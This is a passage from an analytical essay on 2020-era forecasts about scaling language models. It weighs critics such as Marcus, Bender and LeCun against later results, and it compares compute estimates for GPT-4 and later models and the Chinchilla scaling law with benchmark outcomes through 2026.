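Brown and colleagues saw a related problem in pretraining, which gives every token equal weight, so a wrong guess at "not" in a doctor's instructions is penalized no more than an equally wrong guess at "the". They also argued that a useful assistant has to act toward a goal, while GPT-3 only predicts text, so users have to rephrase every task as a prediction. They added that GPT-3 had learned nothing from video or physical interaction, so it lacked much of the context that people have about the world.

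"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, predicted that scaling pure prediction would probably hit limits and that "augmentation with a different approach is likely to be necessary". It suggested learning from people what the model should aim for, using reinforcement learning (training by reward), and adding other kinds of data, such as images.

Developers have since done all three things that Brown and colleagues recommended. This doesn't prove that prediction alone had reached a limit, because companies would adopt any method that helped. Benchmark scores did not stall in the first few years, since the averages for PaLM and GPT-4 were still on Finnveden's trend.

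### Doing the task or guessing the task

Nostalgebraist took a position between the two camps in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post divides the case for scale into four steps:

1. More compute and text will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the entropy of the text.
3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
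4. The loss falls fast enough to make models noticeably smarter at sizes that people can afford.

Nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps but rejected the fourth, because the most valuable abilities might depend on the last small part of the loss above the entropy, which no affordable model would reach. Enthusiasts believed the fourth step because GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but Nostalgebraist thought their tests were too poor to show it.

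A mouse in a maze shows what it can do because there is food at the end, but a language model has only learned to continue text. Confused or ignorant people wrote much of that text, so a wrong answer can be a good continuation. A few-shot score reflects both the ability to do the task and the ability to work out from the prompt what the task is. Larger models are better at both, but people reading charts of these scores tend to credit the whole gain to the ability to do the task. Forecasts that extrapolated few-shot scores have the same problem.

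In a post published in November 2021, Nostalgebraist compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an earlier Google model about 500 times smaller. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well on most of the benchmarks as GPT-3 did with a few examples in the prompt. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompts could not reveal, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the same tasks could have shown which was true, but the researchers most interested in scale mostly relied on prompts. The post included a correction, because a method published that March had already given smaller GPT models a fairer test, and they did about as well as BERT models of similar size.

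Nostalgebraist thought that increasing a model's size mostly made its existing abilities more reliable, and predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks that GPT-3 could almost do, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. Their abstract reasoning would improve but stay weak compared with their other skills, and the improvement would have little effect.

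The forecast about routine work was right, and the one about reasoning was wrong. By 2026, language models were solving research problems in mathematics. But their developers had also trained them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so their success does not disprove the narrower claim that size alone adds few new abilities. The early arithmetic results fit that claim about as well as they fit Branwen's account. A smaller model could already do some two-digit sums, and GPT-3's better score could be the same ability with less noise.

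### Form and meaning

The language researchers Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it trains on. They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to achieve with it, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding is working out that intention from the expression. Training text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so a model cannot learn from it how the two are connected.

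They illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can make small talk, because A only needs coherent replies. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in response to similar-sounding messages. A may accept this, but only because A assumes that a person wrote it and meant something by it. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, and the deception fails.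 Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the same question, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

In July 2020, Bender and Koller also argued that completing "Three plus five equals" correctly was beyond any pure language model. GPT-2 had failed in all five attempts, giving a wrong number in four and no number in the other. But GPT-3, announced two months earlier and trained only on text, could already add two-digit numbers.

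Another of Bender and Koller's examples was a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never on what the programs do. They argued that it could not work out a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests that state the expected output for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that such tests go beyond pure form, and that the developer would have to equip the model to recognize them. The web contains many similar pairings, such as questions with answers and sums with results, so the argument in its strict form applies to few real models. It does not apply to models that also train on images, because Bender and Koller allowed that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with data about the world.

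The larger claim is harder to test. Bender and Koller suggested that if a model trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on paired translations, accurate translation might not require understanding. They could say the same of any other task, so a good score on one cannot count against them. They did predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, but they set no limit on how sensitive it might have to be. Their argument tells us little about which tasks a larger model will be able to do.

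### LeCun's airplanes

In October 2020, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that GPT-3 was "not very good" at answering questions or holding a conversation, and that other approaches worked better. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes his main argument, that scaling up language models to build intelligent machines "is like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". Airplanes may keep setting altitude records, but reaching the moon takes a completely different kind of machine. On this view, steady progress on benchmarks is no evidence that scaling will reach human-level intelligence.

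LeCun pointed to tests by Nabla, a medical technology company whose founders included two of his former colleagues at Facebook. Nabla found that GPT-3 could look up information in long documents and help with simple administration, but lacked the memory, logic and grasp of time that many other tasks required. In one test, GPT-3 overlooked that a patient booking an appointment had to leave by 6 p.m.

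LeCun was wrong to think that this kind of model would make a poor conversation partner. The first version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. His larger claim is much harder to check, because he set no deadline and named no test that a language model will always fail. He still held to that claim after GPT-4 appeared. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* covers his argument that models that write one token at a time will not lead to superhuman intelligence.

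### Marcus and Davis's prompts

In August 2020, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there, supported their criticism of GPT-3 with examples in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review. A colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model.

In one prompt, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, you are a lawyer due in court, and your suit pants are badly stained. Your bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive. In GPT-3's continuation, you decide to wear the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff leads you to the courtroom.

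Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words go together but nothing about the things they stand for. In their view, it had the drinker die because stories with that wording often end in death. GPT-2 had shown the same weaknesses, and they thought a hundredfold increase in scale had helped only a little. They wrote that more data would make the text more fluent but would "not make for trustworthy intelligence".

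Marcus and Davis expected defenders to reply that a better prompt would bring out the right answer. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when they gave the grape juice question a long introduction and presented it as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Branwen and Nostalgebraist instead concluded from such cases that one bad answer doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. Both points are fair, since a model that succeeds only with the right wording may have the ability and still be unreliable.

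Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 of their test runs, of which 71 succeeded, 70 failed and 16 gave flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had left out any that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, had already answered sensibly.

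Marcus and Davis's full list of tests supports their explanation better than their article does. When GPT-3 was set to give its most probable continuation, the drinker ended up in the hospital whether the juice contained bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. Marcus and Davis counted all three as successes. But the story ended similarly when the added liquid was grape juice, so the wording of the story may have mattered more than the liquid.

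### The same prompts on later models

Marcus had published an earlier set of prompts that GPT-2 failed. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 answered them all well when they were introduced as questions for the physicist Stephen Hawking. Critics and supporters then repeated the exercise with each new model.

In June 2022, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that larger models would stop making such mistakes. He gave an updated version of GPT-3 six of the prompts that the original had failed. It got four right and one wrong, and the remaining answer was questionable. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that a test limited to past failures can reveal improvement but not decline. They ran 80 of their original prompts on the updated version, and 50% of its answers succeeded, compared with 45% in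 2020.

The table shows some of the changes. Two answers in the middle column come from runs with different settings.

| Situation in the prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | the drinker dies (wrong) | it won't taste great but is probably fine (flawed) |
| Rain has soaked the flour | dry the flour out (wrong) | buy more flour (right) |
| The dinner table is wider than the doorway | saw the door in half (wrong); take the table apart (right) | turn the table sideways (right) |
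| Suntan lotion in the cranberry juice | the drinker is in the hospital (right); it tastes funny (flawed) | the lotion has no effect (wrong) |
| Six frogs on a log, two leave and three join | seven (right) | five (wrong) |

Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the new answers were much less bizarre and less variable, and that the remaining errors were subtler. Chance could easily produce a 5-point difference in samples this small. The newer model was also an update of GPT-3, not a much larger successor, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of size.

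Marcus wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, the lack of a model of the world, had gone away. He offered Alexander a bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same design and more data, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find plenty, but he disagreed about what the failures proved. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, a later model might solve 100%, and Marcus had not named a kind of problem that would always defeat such models. Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and he did not conclude from the child's mistakes that the child lacked some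 essential mental part.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all 15 of the Marcus prompts it was given. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on these well-known examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had raised a similar suspicion a year earlier, after GPT-3 began giving the same sensible answer every time to a question that had once produced nonsense. Others doubted that leaked examples could explain GPT-4's result, because the published articles mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers. One commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and GPT-4 still did well, which makes leakage a less likely explanation but is too small a test to rule it out.

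Marcus had no doubt that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3, but he pointed to new failures, such as trouble answering questions about the third word of a sentence. He took this to mean that the model did not understand the word "third". A commenter found that GPT-4 could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime, which suggests that the problem was how the model handles strings of text. Marcus also wrote that GPT-4 had made him more convinced that LeCun was right to call such models an off-ramp on the road to general intelligence.

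Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, tested GPT-4 on 21 new reasoning problems. He called its improvement over GPT-3.5 "genuinely impressive" but remained highly skeptical that it could reason. Marcus's prediction that people would easily find failures in GPT-4 was therefore right. But GPT-4 solved his 2020 examples within three years, so they were a poor guide to which failures would last. GPT-4 came before the reinforcement learning that taught later models to work through a problem at length, so Arkoudas's results are weak evidence about those models.

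The retests cannot show whether size or something else fixed the old mistakes. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with far more compute than GPT-3, but also trained it on human feedback. One commenter suggested that Marcus could better test his position by writing prompts that GPT-4 fails and predicting that GPT-5 would also fail most of them.

Not all supporters of scale believed that size alone would be enough. In 2022, Alexander gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted artificial general intelligence would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it would need no further change of approach, apart from basics such as sensors and a longer context. In 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* described a hypothetical model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times more data, including video and photographs, that would also learn to plan and act through reinforcement learning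 on thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 beside that passage reads "Roughly, yes."

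## How large the later models were

The retests of Marcus and Davis's prompts compared GPT-3 with GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. After 2022 the leading companies mostly stopped publishing model sizes. Much of what outsiders know about the largest models comes from Epoch AI, which keeps a dataset of notable models and estimates their training compute from details such as the number of chips and how long training took.

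### Published and estimated sizes

GPT-3's first successors, Gopher, PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG (from Microsoft and Nvidia), have only 1.6 to 3.1 times as many parameters. Their developers also published the number of training tokens, so the method Brown and colleagues used to calculate GPT-3's training compute works for these models too.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3's compute | Where the compute figure comes from |
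|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | developer |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 times | calculated from published figures |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 times | calculated from published figures |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 times | developer |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 times | calculated from published figures |
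| GPT-4 | 2023 | secret | 2 × 10²⁵ | 64 times | Epoch's estimate |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 times | developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion, 37 billion used per token | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 times | calculated from published figures |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | secret | over 10²⁶ | over 320 times | Epoch's estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | secret | perhaps 2 × 10²⁶ | perhaps 640 times | guess from the version number |
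| GPT-5 | 2025 | secret | less than GPT-4.5 | unknown | Epoch's estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | secret | under 10²⁶ | under 320 times | developer, as an upper limit |

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen predicted that PaLM would have the most parameters of any dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Branwen based this on DeepMind's revised scaling law, which favors training on more text over adding parameters. The prediction has held among the leading models whose sizes are public. Llama 3.1, the largest model Meta released in 2024, has three-quarters of PaLM's parameters but took 15 times as much compute to train, because Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

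The estimates are rough, as the one for GPT-4 shows. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the chips could have done about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, but training runs leave much of that capacity unused. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the total is 2.1 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch's figure. At half speed, it is 3.2 × 10²⁵.

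The guess for GPT-4.5 is weaker still. According to Transformer, each full GPT version up to GPT-4 was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, so half a version would mean about 10 times GPT-4. By that pattern, GPT-5 should have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. That estimate covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments leading up to that run are included.

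Anthropic gave outsiders a rare check on these estimates in December 2026. After OpenAI published its own loss figures, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by releasing the loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less, according to a Chinese news report on the post (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

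Anthropic's word "most" allows for some models above the limit, and the company did not say which, but several of the strongest models of 2026 evidently used less than 320 times GPT-3's compute. Anthropic may also train more efficiently than its rivals, as McCandlish believes, so little can be inferred from the limit about models from OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI counted Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If outside estimates tend to be too high, that count may be too.

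### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the 2020 forecasts gave their answers in parameters, but a parameter count no longer means what it did for GPT-3, because a mixture-of-experts model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. Such a model divides many of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small part of the model called a router selects only a few of them to process each token.

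DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with downloadable weights, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them on each token. It is therefore 3.8 times as large as GPT-3 by total parameters but about a fifth as large by parameters in use. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 10 times GPT-3's training compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. It has nearly six times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet it took slightly less compute to train than DeepSeek-V3.

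None of these ratios is right for every purpose. The number of parameters in use largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total number limits how much the model can store. The forecasters fitted their lines to dense models of one design, in which the two numbers are the same. Branwen found the parameter counts of mixture-of-experts models unimpressive and thought little of many early models of this type. In a later note on the same post, Branwen added that the best designs of 2025 barely resembled those of 2021.

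Training compute is easier to compare than total parameter count, because the calculation uses only the parameters that process each token. However, companies differ in whether they include later training stages and earlier failed runs. The comparison below uses compute wherever possible.

### Checking a forecast for GPT-4

In early 2023, *GPT-4 Predictions* estimated that OpenAI would train GPT-4 with about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times GPT-3's compute, with an interquartile range of 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴. Epoch later estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above that range.

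The post then used DeepMind's revised scaling law to estimate GPT-4's loss from its predicted size and amount of training text. It fitted a straight line to the losses and MMLU scores of five earlier models, with each 0.01 drop in loss corresponding to a gain of about 2 points. The line predicted that GPT-4 would score 78.9%. It actually scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3.

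Most of that error came from the compute estimate. With 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided between parameters and text in the most efficient way, the same formula and line give 87.7%. The line reaches 89.8%, the average score of human experts, at about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 105 times GPT-3's compute. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7%, just below the experts, and a year later GPT-4.1 passed them with 90.2%. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model.

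A fit through five points could be this accurate by luck, and GPT-4's compute is an estimate. The trend also could not continue much further, because about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The choice of human baseline matters even more on MMLU than on HellaSwag, because the average person who took the test scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten in 2020.

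### Forecasts and outcomes

The next table sets each forecast beside what happened. Multiples are of GPT-3's parameters or compute, as marked.

| Forecast | Yardstick | Multiple needed | Multiple when a model met the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | human next-word prediction | 2.2 million (compute) | below 1; GPT-2-small, with 1/1,500 of the parameters, already predicted better than people |
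| Barba | human scores on benchmarks | 86 to 114 (parameters) | about 64 (compute) for HellaSwag, with GPT-4; GPT-4 missed the human score on Winogrande |
| Finnveden, 2020 | nearly perfect scores on almost every benchmark | at least 1,000, probably 100,000 to 1 million (compute) | no comparison; OpenAI reported only a few of the scores for GPT-4 |
| Caballero and Neal | 100% on every benchmark | over 100,000 (parameters) | no comparison; faulty questions put 100% out of reach |
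| Hoffmann and colleagues | 95% on HellaSwag | 8 (parameters) | met by GPT-4, whose parameter count is secret |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 95% on PIQA | 580 (parameters) | not met by Gemma 3, which scored 86.4% at 0.07 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 94% on Winogrande | over 11,000 (parameters) | not met by GPT-4, which scored 87.5% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 84% on Social IQa | over 5.7 million (parameters) | 0.05, with Yi 9B |
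| *GPT-4 Predictions*, its line extended | expert scores on MMLU | 105 (compute) | met by GPT-4.1, whose compute is secret; GPT-4 was 3.4 points short at 64 |
| Owen | 80% on BIG-Bench | 190 (compute) | no comparison; developers later mostly reported a harder subset |
| Synapse count | as many parameters as the brain has synapses | 570 to 5,700 (parameters) | no comparison; the method names no task |
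| Direct Approach | a scientific paper that a judge cannot tell from a person's | about 30 million (compute) | no comparison; nobody has run the test |
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | 30,000 to 3 × 10¹⁷ (compute) | not met |

Only three rows give a multiple for both the forecast and the outcome, and in all three the forecast was too high. Barba's HellaSwag forecast was off by less than a factor of two, if his multiple is read as compute, while the Social IQa forecast was off by a factor of more than 100 million.

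The table cannot show that the forecasts were too high in general. The comparison leaves out any forecast whose target no model has met, so a forecast that was too low would show up only as a missed target. Hoffmann and colleagues' HellaSwag figure may be an example. Among open models with published sizes, those that came closest to the human score have 32 billion parameters. GPT-4 reached that score, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether it has many more parameters than the forecast 1.4 trillion or somewhat fewer.

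Finnveden's case is the most frustrating, because his was the most careful of the benchmark forecasts. According to OpenAI, models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, which would put the compute needed to match people at about 64 times GPT-3's. But Finnveden found that GPT-4 did no better than his trend predicted, and it was still behind people on Winogrande. Companies stop reporting benchmark scores once they stop rising, so the full set of results needed to test his curve may never exist.

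### The loss since GPT-3

Branwen's estimate was based on a loss half as large as GPT-3's. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that show how far the loss fell in the company's models. The figures measure how well each model, after pretraining, predicts code from OpenAI's codebase that it did not see in training.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
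|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| a 2026 model that produced major results in mathematics | about 0.76 |

From GPT-3.5 to the 2026 model, the loss on code fell by 23%, less than half the fall Branwen had thought necessary. By the 2020 formula, a 23% fall takes about 250 times the compute, but the formula describes web text, and better methods can lower the loss without more compute. Pachocki left GPT-3 out of the comparison because predicting code is a poor measure of a model trained mostly on other text. Nobody has measured people on this code, so the figures can't show when models passed people. They do make it less likely that a model must halve GPT-3's loss before it can do difficult intellectual work.

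Part of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The test data was also small. Mowshowitz notes that the curve shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, followed by a large fall to GPT-6.2.

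Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI does not know the entropy of its data, a number the Direct Approach requires. So even a company that knows the exact losses of all its models cannot do that calculation reliably.

A larger model was not always more capable. IT之家 reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) than o3 (0.902), a smaller model that OpenAI had trained heavily to reason. But o3 scored 149 on the index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

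### Dates and costs

The compute used in the largest training runs grew more slowly than Branwen had assumed in 2020. The earlier of Branwen's two dates, around 2027, depended on that compute continuing to double every 3.4 months. At that pace, it would have grown about 110,000-fold between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok-3 in February 2025. If Grok-3 used just over 10²⁶ FLOP, compute actually grew about 320-fold, doubling about every seven months.

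One reason is a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them for about three months, and the company also needed chips to answer users and run experiments. Releasing a model 100 times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which Josh You considered unrealistic. A release every three years would still require fivefold growth a year.

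Safety concerns also slowed scaling in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI announced in August that it had temporarily slowed its scaling because more capable models are riskier to develop and test. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The cost forecasts were more accurate than the forecasts of the size needed. *GPT-4 Predictions* includes a calculation that training GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100 chips, or about $2.5 million at $3 per chip-hour. At the same price, GPT-4's 25,000 chips for 95 days would cost about $170 million. Barba had predicted $300 million to $1.3 billion for a model that matched people on benchmarks. Scaled to GPT-4's compute, which was 64 times GPT-3's, his prices give $260 million to $770 million. He therefore overestimated the cost by a factor of between 1.5 and 4.5, which is a small error given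 that each of his technical inputs could have been wrong by a factor of ten.

The price of the final training run is now a poor guide to what a model costs to develop. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes developing a leading model as a multibillion-dollar undertaking, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $290 million on chips three times as fast as an A100, if they also rented for $3 an hour. The 2020 forecasters priced a single run, but most of the money is now spent outside the final run. Second Thoughts also estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, while the largest runs grew by a factor of about 40 from PaLM to Grok-3, if Grok-3 was near Epoch's threshold.

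Metaculus users forecast GPT-4's release date well. *GPT-4 Predictions* reports that they gave a 50% chance of a release by May 2023. OpenAI released it that March. Forecasts of what models could do, and when, were wrong more often.

### Which way the forecasts erred

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

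| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
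| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two questions, but his forecasts were still far too low. On mathematics he had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also assumed that equal gains in benchmark scores took equal amounts of progress. On an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model scoring near zero may soon improve quickly. Finnveden's curves for GPT-3 already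 had this shape, so they could be used to predict fast gains from low scores.

Todd judged his own forecasts and chose which others to include, so his results are not a random sample. Forecasters appear more accurate in a survey that Epoch AI scored for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. These forecasts looked only one year ahead, which probably helped. FrontierMath scores more than doubled in the nine months after the forecasts fell due.

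Planned Obsolescence reported that the progress of language models had also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, before the 18 months Todd describes. But some forecasts did run ahead of events. Events as a whole have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, although its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own median for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also prove too high.

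## What improved besides size

PaLM, the largest dense model with a published size, has only about three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Parameter count explains little of the difference between GPT-3 and the models of 2026. Developers used far more training compute and also learned to get more out of each operation. They changed the balance between parameters and training text, improved the design of their models, chose better text, and trained models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

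### Balancing size and text

For two years after GPT-3, developers put nearly all their extra compute into adding parameters. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG has 530 billion parameters and trained on only 270 billion tokens. Developers were following a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published at OpenAI in 2020, which held that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

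Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula that the Direct Approach later used:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

As before, N stands for parameters, T for training tokens and E for the floor. A/N^α is the error that comes from the model being too small, and B/T^β is the error that comes from too little text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a fixed budget of C operations fixes the product N × T at C/6. A developer who doubles the size must halve the text. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in size lowers the first error by exactly as much as the matching cut in text raises the second:

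αA/N^α = βB/T^β

Under the fitted constants, the best model size grows as the 0.46 power of compute and the best amount of text as the 0.54 power. Hoffmann and colleagues also found the best size directly from their training runs in two other ways, and both gave exponents of almost exactly 0.5. With ten times the compute, the best model size and amount of text therefore each grow about threefold. In practice, the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter.

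Training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. At that ratio, GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ operations would have been enough for a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter, so by that ratio GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its compute.

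By the formula's published constants, GPT-3's loss was about 0.31 nats above the floor, and 0.25 of that came from too little text. But Epoch could not reproduce those constants. Its replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also found their error ranges, such as 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. Epoch's corrected constants put GPT-3 about 0.19 nats above the floor, with 0.13 due to too little text. They still imply that about 50 billion parameters would have been best for GPT-3's compute budget. Depending on the constants, a well-balanced model could have reached GPT-3's loss with a third to two-thirds of the compute. An infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have removed only a fifth to a third of the loss above the floor. This weakens any 2020 forecast that multiplied the parameters without adding text, as Barba's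 cost estimate did.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the 2020 error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set up their runs. Training software adjusts the parameters by large amounts at first and smaller amounts towards the end, and the loss drops as the adjustments shrink. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same number of tokens and took the losses for shorter runs from partway through, before the adjustments had shrunk, so those losses were too high. The excess was largest for the shortest runs. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, and the need for text seem to grow more slowly with the budget than it does. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, which was too small to show a slight bend in the curve.

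To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training Gopher, which is four times larger.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-Bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (high-school reading questions) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Winogrande | 70.1% | 74.9% |
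| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Social IQa | 50.6% | 51.3% |

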